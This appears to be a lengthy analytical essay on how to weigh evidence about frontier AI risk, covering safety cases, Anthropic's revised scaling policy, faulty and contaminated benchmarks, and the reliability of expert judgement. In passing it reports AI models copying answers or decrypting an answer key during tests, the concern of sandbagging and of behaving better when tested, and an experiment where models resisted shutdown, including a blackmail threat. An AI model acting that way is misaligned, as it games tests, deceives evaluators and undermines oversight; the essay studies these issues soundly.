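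An AI tester who says "In 6 of 40 conversations, the model praised a plan to stop taking prescribed medicine" is giving expert evidence. "I don't think it's ready" is an opinion, and the evaluator should ask what the tester saw. This standard would exclude much of what people call vibes, including most of the answers in Anthropic's staff survey, but not the testers' experience, as long as they can describe some of it.

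GRADE's ratings aren't likelihood ratios, and its users don't multiply them. But an evaluator who gives a piece of evidence a low rating could reasonably move its likelihood ratio closer to 1 before using it.

### Safety cases

Engineers already have a standard form for an argument that draws on many kinds of evidence, called a *safety case*. A developer states a main claim, such as "This model won't help an amateur to release a dangerous virus," and divides it into narrower claims, such as that the model's advice is too unreliable for an amateur to follow, that filters block the relevant questions, and that staff would notice repeated attempts. Each claim needs evidence and an explanation of why the evidence supports it. A tester who has tricked the filter can then challenge a specific claim.

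Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers have since written them for cars, aircraft and high-rise buildings. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) explored their use for the most advanced AI models, but said it was still unclear what such a case would look like.

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering and law, think AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the method. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers reduced its risks at every stage of design, not just because the test planes didn't crash. AI safety cases usually start when the model is finished and rely on tests having found nothing wrong. One published example includes evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, but no argument connecting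 the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues want developers to start the case before training, with a list of possible hazards, and keep it up to date until they retire the model.

Kaur's calculations are a further reason not to rest a safety case on clean tests. A safety case is unsound if its conclusion is stated with more confidence than all its evidence could justify. However, Kaur hasn't worked out how to combine different kinds of evidence, so the calculations are more useful as a warning than as a method.

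*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* quotes the view of Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, that writing a safety case could have "bad epistemic effects" because it makes researchers argue that a model is safe. He would prefer them to concentrate on collecting evidence. A reader of Redwood Research's blog replied that calling the document a risk report would hardly change what people put in it. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risk, but they recognise the problem. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a case that has become a formality approving what the company had already decided.

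Greenblatt also doubts that companies will make safety cases strong enough to be reassuring. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, he suggests that such a case might have to show that a company's total risk of causing an existential catastrophe over its lifetime is below 0.25%.

### Anthropic's change from thresholds to risk reports

Anthropic is the best-known example of a developer moving towards this view. The 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy centred on if-then commitments. In 2024 the company stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead required an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. Version 3.0, in effect from 24 February 2026, went much further.

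Anthropic (2026) explained that its models had often come close to a threshold without clearly crossing it, which it calls a "zone of ambiguity". In biology, the models passed most of the quick tests, which left the risk neither clearly low nor clearly high. A large laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such a trial ends, the company has stronger models. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) had said that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

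Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still lists thresholds, but at each one Anthropic now calls for a "strong argument" that the risk is under control, where earlier versions listed required safeguards. Most of these are recommendations to the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't promise to follow alone. It does promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must describe the ways its models could cause a catastrophe, the test results and other evidence, the safeguards, the remaining risk, and why the benefits justify it. The report goes through the same kind of internal review as the test findings on a new model, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer again have the final say.

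Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives a further reason in his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Under the old policy, deciding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause development. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models lacked the relevant abilities, although he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions. He argues that a Risk Report is easier to write honestly because it describes the risk, whatever its level, and doesn't have to show that the company has met a standard.

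### Whether a written argument can be bent

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that a company can always write a safety case that convinces itself if it wants the result badly enough. The old thresholds were meant to force Anthropic to take an expensive step or admit that it hadn't. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to make a good argument and also decides what counts as one. Even readers who trust Anthropic to do this might not trust every other developer that copies the policy.

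Anthropic can also change the policy. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four revisions since February, one of which altered the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The company says it made this change to track the danger more closely, but an outsider can't easily tell whether such a change improves the policy or is just convenient for the company.

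Putting numbers in the argument doesn't prevent this. In the worked example, the clean run and the flag left a 44% probability of elevated risk. Suppose a manager who wants to release the model says that the tester probably flags 30% of safer models, not 15%, and that the prior odds should be 1 to 9 because earlier models caused no trouble. Neither change is outrageous, but together they reduce the probability to 15%. If the bar for adding safeguards was 25%, the model can now be released without them.

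Defenders reply that decisions about thresholds can be biased too, and that outsiders are less likely to notice. Karnofsky's account suggests that staff who dread the consequences of crossing a threshold have a motive to decide that the model is just below it, and the public sees only the decision. The manager in the example at least has to write down 30% and 1 to 9, so a critic can ask to see the tester's record or redo the calculation with other figures. Because Anthropic had published its reasoning, METR was able to say that the company hadn't adequately supported its conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 and AI research.

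This is a good reply to the claim that written arguments are worse than thresholds at revealing bias, but it doesn't answer the complaint that nothing has to happen once someone has found the bias. Williams and Freund, writing for the AI governance research centre GovAI, take that complaint seriously in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They first reacted rather negatively to the new policy, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause. They came to think it better for a company to be honest about its limits than to maintain a commitment it would probably break. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports.

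Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to get an outside review only if a report both covers a model that could dramatically speed up AI research and leaves out important information. In April, Anthropic also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors, the power to ask for a review and approve the reviewers. A review leads to a public report but can't stop a release.

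The company could adopt some remedies itself. Evaluators could settle the prior odds, the testers' records and the bar for action before they see any results, and publish a reason for every later change. The manager would then have to explain why nobody had proposed the two adjustments earlier. This keeps the best feature of fixed thresholds, commitment in advance, while leaving room for unexpected evidence.

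Another remedy is to have a second team write the strongest argument that the model is dangerous. Some AI researchers have recommended reviewing such a "risk case" alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues are wary, because engineers originally proposed risk cases as a replacement for safety cases, and authorities including the UK Ministry of Defence rejected them. That history is a weaker objection to using both than to replacing one with the other, particularly when employees of the company that wants to release the model write the safety case.

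Karnofsky and the critics disagree more fundamentally about what should follow from a report's conclusion. If a bad conclusion forces the company to stop, the report's writers are under pressure to avoid it. If it doesn't, they can be candid, but the company can carry on. One possible solution is to separate the people who write the argument from those who decide whether it is good enough. Anthropic's own policy says that third parties should ideally make that decision for all the leading developers. The critics' worry would then apply to the third party, since a government that could veto any release might use the veto for purposes unrelated to safety.

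## How much weight published results can bear

People who hold any of the four views can accept that a published result is sometimes wrong. Before arguing about whether judgement may overrule a result, they need to know what is wrong with it and whether the fault makes the score too high or too low. Researchers and companies measured several faults in 2025 and 2026. Some make a model look more capable or safer than it is, others make it look less so, and a single score can have both kinds.

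### Wrong and unfair questions

SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. For each one, the model gets a description of a bug and the code from before the fix. It solves the problem if its repair passes a set of hidden tests.

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% of the problems had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve, even for the most capable model or person.

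The most common fault was that tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. In one problem, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so many correct fixes failed. Other tests checked for work that the description didn't ask for. In one case, the description covered one bug but the tests covered three.

About 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%, are faulty. If the other 418 are sound, a model that solved all of those and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so most of the missing 19 points could have been due to faulty problems rather than limits in the model's ability.

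Faulty questions like these make a model look less able than it is. That may only annoy the developer of a coding product, but on a test of a dangerous ability it would support the false conclusion that the model lacks that ability.

Epoch AI found errors on a larger scale in FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard original mathematics problems. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) says that the June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left a set of 338. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a post by the marketing agency Digital Applied, reports that scores rose across the board after the correction but the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. If so, the old scores would usually have led someone to the right choice between two models, but could easily have misled someone judging whether a model had reached a fixed level.

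Tests can also be too easy to pass. When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, it recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public problems. It withdrew the recommendation in July, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains why. An automated filter flagged 286 problems, which human-supervised AI agents and teams of five engineers then reviewed separately. The agents' review counted 200 broken problems and the engineers counted 249. In 4% to 9% of the benchmark's problems, the main fault was a test so weak that an incomplete fix could pass.

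These counts are hard to reconcile with the scores. If models could pass every problem with a weak test but none of the other broken ones, the highest possible score would be about 75% to 77%, but the best models had already reached 80.3%. Either some of the "broken" problems were solvable, or models were getting answers from somewhere else.

### Answers the model had already seen

OpenAI had found evidence of leaked answers in its first audit. Its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 problems the company had identified as almost impossible. One required a parameter that the description didn't specify. The model's reasoning included roughly which version of the software had introduced that parameter, which suggests that the project's release notes were in its training data.

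OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each problem over 15 turns. Because GPT-5 had the answers, OpenAI used a further model to check that GPT-5 hadn't given them away in the strongest cases. All three models could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for at least some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could do so when given only a problem's identification number.

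SWE-bench Verified had both leaked answers, which raise a score, and unfair questions, which lower it. Suppose a model passes 400 of the 500 problems (80%), including 31 that it could solve only from memory because they are faulty. Without the 82 faulty problems, it passes 369 of 418, or 88%, so the raw score understated its ability despite the 31 undeserved passes.

The 88% could still be too high, because the model may have memorized answers to some of the sound problems. Evaluators can correct a benchmark by deleting a few bad questions, but contamination is a reason to replace it, because they can't remove memorized answers from a model.

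Models may also find answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, describes an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. The audit found that Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the fix from those records or the web in 63% of its successful solutions. When Cursor closed off the records and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

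The audit reached Hyrax second-hand, and Cursor has a competing model, although that model's score fell too. A model that copied an answer may still have been able to solve the problem itself. Copied solutions made up about 55 points of the original score, but the score fell by only 14 points, so the model apparently could have solved about three-quarters of those problems without copying.

Correcting for leaked answers sometimes changes a score very little. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web. After finding that Claude Opus 4.6 had answered 11 of the benchmark's questions in an unintended way, Anthropic blocked the leaked answers and reran those questions. The model still got eight right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic published the corrected figure, and the difference is unlikely to affect any decision.

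### Testers who don't get the best out of a model

Even a sound test can give a misleading score if the testers set the model up badly. RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, scales scores so that 0 is the starting point and 1 matches a reference solution. The same model scored 0.21 in one laboratory's run on a subset of the tasks and 0.51 in METR's run.

Anthropic's experimental scaffold and Naptime revealed similar gaps. Weak elicitation in a test of safeguards makes the model look safer than it is, because unskilled attackers don't break through.

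An evaluator can often detect weak elicitation by reading the failed attempts. METR (2024) recommends that evaluators sort failures by whether better elicitation would fix them. If a model fails because it can't follow the required format or doesn't try to use its tools, the failure doesn't show that it lacks the ability being tested. METR also recommends testing the best-performing version of the model and its scaffold when several exist.

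OpenAI similarly advises third-party evaluators to use the strongest credible set-up, with the tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have. When they compare two systems, it advises them to keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. A developer that spends a month getting the best out of its own model and an afternoon on a competitor's will exaggerate its lead, even if it reports both scores accurately.

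### Models that recognise the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. It can raise or lower a score.

Anthropic reports that in two of the 11 BrowseComp cases, Claude Opus 4.6 guessed that it was taking a test, identified the benchmark and decrypted the answer key, which raised its score. A model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* summarises the concern in Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report that a model might underperform to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. Its score on a test of dangerous abilities would then be too low.

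A model that recognises a test of its behaviour will probably look better than it is. Anthropic reported that its models recognised the evaluation in some scenarios and changed their behaviour. It also acknowledged that its measurements of this are imperfect and that models may recognise tests more often than its researchers believe. This effect is much harder to correct for than a faulty question because its size is uncertain.

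A writer for Redwood Research argues that current evidence does little to show that evaluators would notice if a model were hiding something. Some of that evidence comes from auditing games, in which one team gives a model a hidden flaw and another team tries to find it. Anthropic concluded that its Mythos Preview model probably had no unknown propensities that would add to the risk, but it was only "moderately confident".

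Evaluators can reduce the problem with more realistic tests, and Anthropic has started building scenarios from real transcripts of internal work. Until such tests are convincing, evaluators should discount good behaviour, as they would in a honeypot test. Bad behaviour isn't conclusive either, since a model may treat an obviously artificial scenario as fiction and play along.

### Choosing which results to publish

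Developers decide which scores to put in a launch announcement. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers the 231 benchmarks that 11 companies highlighted in 139 model releases during 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one company's releases, and 38.5% appeared in only one release.

This leaves readers with few scores they can compare. It doesn't prove that anyone hid a bad score, since a company may need an unusual test for an unusual product. But developers who choose their own tests can make a model look better than it is, even if every figure is accurate. Suppose two models are equally good and chance decides which does better on each of 20 benchmarks. Each model will do better on about ten, and its developer can truthfully announce those wins.

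Readers can check which benchmarks a developer reported for its previous model and ask why any are missing from the new report. OpenAI published a good reason for dropping SWE-bench Verified. If a developer drops a benchmark without explanation, readers can look for results from an independent organisation or run the benchmark themselves.

### Tests that measure something else

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. A test can lack it even if the questions are fair, the answers are secret and the testers are skilled.

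Anthropic used refusal rates as an example in the recommendations it published in November 2026. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals, but Ryan quotes the company as saying, "When a user is in crisis, simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure". Anthropic therefore recommends measuring how often a model rejects harmless requests as well as how often it complies with harmful ones.

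Refusal rates can also miss harm that develops over a conversation. Kumari describes Anthropic's example of a user who gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, so a test that grades each answer separately could pass a model that helps with the scam. Anthropic instead simulates the whole conversation and fails the model if any answer is inappropriate.

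Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They found that 79% of them relied mainly or only on pass rates, and only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm. Their example from Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, shows what a refusal rate leaves out. The model refused 97.8% of harmful requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxic language, which look like similar results. Yu and colleagues multiplied the share it didn't refuse by how common each kind of request was in a large collection of real conversations:

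(1 − 0.978) × 0.0005 ≈ 0.00001 for self-harm

(1 − 0.951) × 0.0014 ≈ 0.00007 for hate and toxic language

By this estimate, the model would answer a harmful request of the second kind about six times as often. The calculation assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as benchmark ones, and it does not account for which kind of answer does more damage. The correction is rough, but it brings the figure closer to what an evaluator wants to know.

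Poor construct validity can also exaggerate what a model can do. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted real programming issues and passed the tests written by the projects' maintainers 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand, and none was good enough to add to the project as is. The tests showed that the core of the code often worked, but a maintainer also needs the rest of the submission to be usable.

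Some behaviour tests make models look more dangerous than they are. *Scheming evaluations* test whether a model will secretly do things its developers don't want. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that in July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute criticised many of these tests for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. In an Anthropic experiment, models that learned of a plan to shut them down tried to prevent it, and Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a user's affair. Much of the press coverage didn't mention that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had closed off the model's other options until they got it.

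Aengus Lynch, who led that study, told Transformer that he wanted to show people what the risks look like. The experiment shows that a model can behave this way under pressure, but not how often one would do so in ordinary use, so an evaluator who treated the result as a rate for ordinary use would overstate the risk. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR more generally that it was very difficult to make sure that results are informative outside the settings of the test.

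### A trial in a real laboratory

This problem matters most for thresholds in biology, because models do very well on written tests of knowledge. Epoch AI reviewed the companies' tests in 2025 and concluded that they made it plausible that AI could help amateurs develop biological weapons, but didn't provide strong evidence of it. The tests arguably left out the physical difficulties of laboratory work. Epoch AI still thought Anthropic was largely justified in applying its ASL-3 safeguards, and said trials with people in real laboratories were probably necessary to settle the question.

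Hong and colleagues published such a trial in February 2026. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to a group that could use AI models or a group that had only the internet. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together represent the main steps of a virology procedure. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know which group each participant was in.

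In the AI group, 5.2% of people completed the whole procedure, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling the tasks gave an estimate that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

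The trial is good evidence that a high knowledge score doesn't translate directly into practical help for beginners, but weaker evidence that the help is negligible. Only four or five people in each group finished the procedure, so the main comparison could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and the pooled estimate is compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate.

The participants were also novices using models from mid-2025, so the result doesn't show what a stronger model would do, or what an expert could do with one. Because of this trial, an evaluator could reasonably give a multiple-choice score less weight as evidence about amateurs, but would need a new trial to declare a 2026 model harmless.

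### What the developers of safety benchmarks say

The people who build these tests have doubts about them too. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks covering subjects such as mental health, bias and toxic language. Four of the developers were working in industry at the time.

The developers said that safety benchmarks should measure progress, compare models and help hold companies accountable, but they often didn't know whether anyone used theirs. Those in industry said their companies based important decisions on red-teaming, records of real use and user feedback rather than published benchmarks. One developer thought companies publicised safety scores partly as public relations, and another worried that the scores could give a "false sense" of safety.

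Only one of the five developers regularly updated his benchmark. He assumed that models would learn any question soon after he published it, so he estimated an expiry date for each set of questions. The others had not updated theirs and had no plans to, because updates were expensive and they had little reason to think anyone would benefit. An evaluator who relies on a safety benchmark should therefore check when its developers last revised it.

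The benchmark developers also had trouble getting experts to agree on what counts as harm. One who worked on a mental health benchmark held repeated training sessions and several rounds of labelling, but said that even psychiatric clinicians struggled to agree. Another thought such disagreement was legitimate, since a stereotype in one country may mean nothing in another. If she is right, a single safety score partly reflects whose opinion its developers adopted.

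Five people, mostly from the researchers' own contacts, can't represent the whole field. Their accounts also don't show that the companies' private methods work better. Outsiders can rarely examine those methods, but anyone could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified.

### Specific and general distrust

These problems don't justify ignoring benchmarks and trusting experienced people instead. Knowing that benchmarks are unreliable gives an evaluator no reason to treat a particular model as riskier or safer than its score suggests. Benchmarks are unreliable whether the model scored well or badly, and some defects raise scores while others lower them. An evaluator who gives the result no weight is left with what she believed before the test, and distrusting the benchmark doesn't make that belief more accurate.

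A specific reason to doubt a published score includes a defect, the direction in which it pushes the score, and evidence other people can check, such as an unfair question or a transcript in which the model copies an answer. Ideally it also includes an estimate of how much the defect changed the score. Leaked answers added 0.24 percentage points to Claude Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp and apparently about 14 to Claude Opus 4.8 Max's on SWE-Bench Pro. Only the second effect is large enough to be a good reason to change a decision.

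Even specific reasons can mislead if people look only where they expect to find helpful ones. OpenAI's first audit covered problems that o3 often failed, so it was likely to find faults that lower scores. A problem that every model passed because its tests were too weak would not have entered the sample. The second audit screened the whole benchmark and found faults of both kinds. Evaluators should likewise review some of a model's correct answers as well as its wrong ones.

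A result with none of these defects can still carry little weight, as Kaur's calculations about clean runs and rare harms show. When a result does have a defect, the evaluator can give it less weight, fix the fault and recalculate the score, or run a new test.

| Defect | Effect on the result | How to detect it | What it justifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or unfair questions | Ability looks too low | Have specialists review questions the model failed | Correcting the score |
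| Tests that accept incomplete work | Ability looks too high | Review passed answers by hand | Correcting the score, or a new test if the fault is common |
| Answers in the training data | Ability looks too high | Ask the model to recall the questions, and try it on fresh ones | A new test with unpublished questions |
| Answers within reach during the test | Ability looks too high | Search transcripts for copied answers | Correcting the score after blocking the source and rerunning |
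| Weak elicitation | Ability looks too low, or safeguards too strong | Read failed attempts and try a better set-up | A new run, with no rule-out until then |
| Evaluation awareness | Behaviour usually looks too good, and ability may look too low or too high | Read the model's reasoning and compare artificial tests with realistic ones | Discounting good behaviour and building a more realistic test |
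| Selective publication | The model looks too good overall | Compare with the tests reported for earlier models, and look for independent scores | Discounting the published set until the missing results are available |
| Poor construct validity | Either direction | Ask what else could produce the score, and compare it with results in real use | A new test of the broader claim, while keeping the result for the narrower one |

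## How far informal judgement can be trusted

Evaluators can often find the faults in a published result because its method is public. A hunch has no method to inspect, but an evaluator can still ask how someone formed it, whether that person's earlier hunches were right, and whether the person would have learned of any mistakes.

### When intuition is reliable

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Gary Klein, also a psychologist, studied firefighters and others who made good decisions quickly under pressure. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) argues that an expert's intuition deserves trust when two conditions hold. The environment must be regular enough that the signs an expert notices predict particular outcomes. The expert must also have had long practice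 in it, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn which signs matter.

Some nurses who look after premature babies could tell that a baby had a serious infection before blood tests detected it. The early signs were real, and the nurses soon learned whether the baby was ill. People who pick shares for a living get feedback too, but share prices are so unpredictable that they can learn little from it. Anaesthetists see the effects of what they do almost at once, whereas radiologists may never hear whether they read a scan correctly.

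People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a doctor in the early twentieth century who had a reputation for detecting typhoid before his patients had any symptoms. He did it by feeling their tongues, and he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was giving them the disease.

Kahneman and Klein add that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, and that experts often can't tell where their skill ends. Someone may be excellent at one part of a job, no better than a beginner at another, and equally confident about both. The table applies their two conditions to five things people judge about AI systems.

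| Judgement | Are there regular signs to learn? | Does the judge soon find out? |
|---|---|---|
| This model flatters people | Yes, in its wording | Yes, within a few exchanges |
| This code is correct | Mostly | Usually, when someone runs it |
| This model saves me time | Some, but they vary with the task | No, because nobody does the same task both ways |
| With better tools, this model could do a colleague's job in three months | Few, because nobody has seen it happen | Only if someone checks three months later |
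| This model won't help to cause a catastrophe | Very few | Only if it does |

A sign that was reliable in earlier models can also disappear in a new one. Experts who red-teamed Claude Opus 4.6 told Anthropic that it presented plausible and implausible ideas with similar confidence. A tester who had learned from earlier models to distrust hesitant answers could not have relied on hesitation to spot its implausible ideas.

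### Developers who misjudged their own speed

METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) tests the third judgement in the table directly. In early 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for about five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from their own projects, such as bugs to fix and features to add. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI tools. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's models of the time.

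Before they started, the programmers in METR's study predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. METR put the plausible range at 2% to 39% longer, so the programmers were wrong about the direction of the effect even at the low end. Economists and machine learning researchers were also wrong, predicting time savings of 39% and 38%.

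These skilled people were judging their own work and knew how long each task had taken, but they never learned how long it would have taken the other way. Without that comparison, years of experience couldn't correct a mistaken impression.

METR's trial was small, and its participants knew their projects so well that AI may have had little to add. METR warned against applying the 19% slowdown to other programmers or later tools.

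METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports different results from a second trial, which began in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more.

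METR thought that even these figures were probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they were keeping some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. Those were probably the tasks where AI helped most. METR concluded that the data gave an unreliable signal and began to redesign the experiment.

Programmers who felt faster with AI in early 2026 were probably right, but their feeling was weak evidence, because programmers felt the same way in early 2025, when AI was apparently slowing them down. A report of feeling faster therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it barely helps an evaluator tell whether AI is speeding programmers up.

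But the published result went out of date within a year. The trial was sound, but by 2026 hardly anyone was still using the tools it tested, so the 19% was a poor reason to dismiss programmers' enthusiasm. The change of tools was a specific reason to set the result aside, and METR's second trial supported doing so.

### Experts who underestimated progress

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict events, surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), it reported that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert it surveyed is substantially underestimating progress.

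In a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

The programmers overestimated how much AI was already helping them, whereas the expert forecasters underestimated how fast it would improve. Both errors can occur together, because benchmark scores can rise faster than experts predicted while AI remains of little help to someone who knows a million lines of code thoroughly. An evaluator who wants to correct for bias in an expert's opinion therefore needs to know whether the expert was describing the present or predicting the future.

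People can check forecasts, which gives them an advantage over most informal judgements. The institute could say how wrong the experts were because each had given a number and a date.

### The survey that ruled out automated research

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed its threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's job. Most of its tests could no longer help it decide. The model scored 0.61, just above the cut-off of 0.6, on a set of research tasks designed so that anyone fit for an entry-level job should be able to do most of them. It solved about 21 of 45 harder problems in SWE-bench Verified, just short of half, but OpenAI's audit of that benchmark suggests that a couple of unfair questions could account for the shortfall.

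The model failed one difficult test, writing a compiler (a program that translates code into a form computers can run) for an unfamiliar programming language. It passed 66% of the complex checks, below the 90% cut-off. Anthropic didn't base its argument on this result. It described that whole group of tests as saturated or nearly so and said it would stop using them.

Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey that asked 16 technical staff whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to its tools and scaffolding. METR, which later saw the questions, reports that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

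Eleven people chose that answer. Three said such a replacement was likely with the improvements, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers. Several had also made statements that conflicted with those answers, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with a person's help. According to Anthropic, all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic reported the result as 0 of 16.

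Anthropic surveyed its staff because it thought a model's effect on the company's own research might be a better guide than a fixed set of tasks. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users, whose work may be unusually easy to automate, so this one included people from general research and infrastructure. Anthropic acknowledged the drawback that people who use a model less know less about it.

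The staff also explained their answers. They said the model lacked "taste", struggled to change its plans when it learned something new, and missed consequences of its changes that no test covered. Some said it could finish a week's work for an entry-level researcher in under a day with some hand-holding. Anthropic could have counted these observations and compared them with the work of new researchers. It learned more from them than from the headline figure that people repeated.

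It was reasonable to follow up with confused respondents, but Anthropic contacted only people whose answers pointed one way. If two of the other eleven had also misread the question and imagined too hard a threshold, nobody would have found out. Anthropic should have contacted everyone or no one.

Anthropic called the case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and said that it was in a "gray zone". It hadn't set a cut-off for the survey in advance, although it said it would expect many staff to answer yes about a model that had crossed the threshold.

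The decision made less practical difference than it might seem. If Anthropic had decided that the model was over the threshold, its policy would have required ASL-3 security, which the model already had, and a written case on the risk that the model would pursue goals of its own. Anthropic chose to publish a report on that risk anyway. It relied on its staff's judgement to classify the model, but took precautions as if that judgement might be wrong.

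Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), its first under the new policy, soon used the same 16 survey answers to support a second conclusion, that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. The policy had raised the bar from doing one entry-level job to doing all the work needed to advance a field. The survey is better evidence about the higher bar, because a model that can't replace a junior researcher can't replace the whole research staff. But it provides little evidence about how fast progress could get while people were still in charge.

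### What METR found

METR examined the survey twice, once in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), as Anthropic's report also relied on the survey. The review says that "0 of 16" somewhat overstated the result, given how five respondents had first answered. METR doubted that a small staff survey would reliably catch dangerous new abilities, and thought it was still feasible to build tests that would establish an upper limit on what the model could do.

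In May, METR published a review of the automated research chapter in the Risk Report. For each main claim, METR rated whether the reasoning supported it, whether Anthropic had given enough clear information, and whether METR agreed. The reasoning and the information could each be "sufficient" or have "significant" or "critical" issues. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim without overturning the report's main conclusion, and a critical issue is serious enough that METR disagrees with that conclusion. The table gives the ratings from the updated version of the review.

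| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | Information | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at or very close to full automation of research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not rated | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research by this or a weaker Anthropic model is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
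| The same would hold if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not rated | Yes |
| If Anthropic becomes less sure of this, its reports must become more thorough | Sufficient | Not rated | Yes |

METR's most damaging objection concerned the lowest answer, "Unlikely", which someone would have chosen whether they thought the chance was 1% or 49%. If all 16 people had thought it was 40%, Anthropic could truthfully have reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold, but it could hardly have called the chance very low. METR suggested adding an answer such as "Very unlikely" for chances under 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

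It also doubted that the staff were well calibrated, citing its own trial with programmers. It was especially sceptical that people could say how much a model they had hardly used could improve with better tools.

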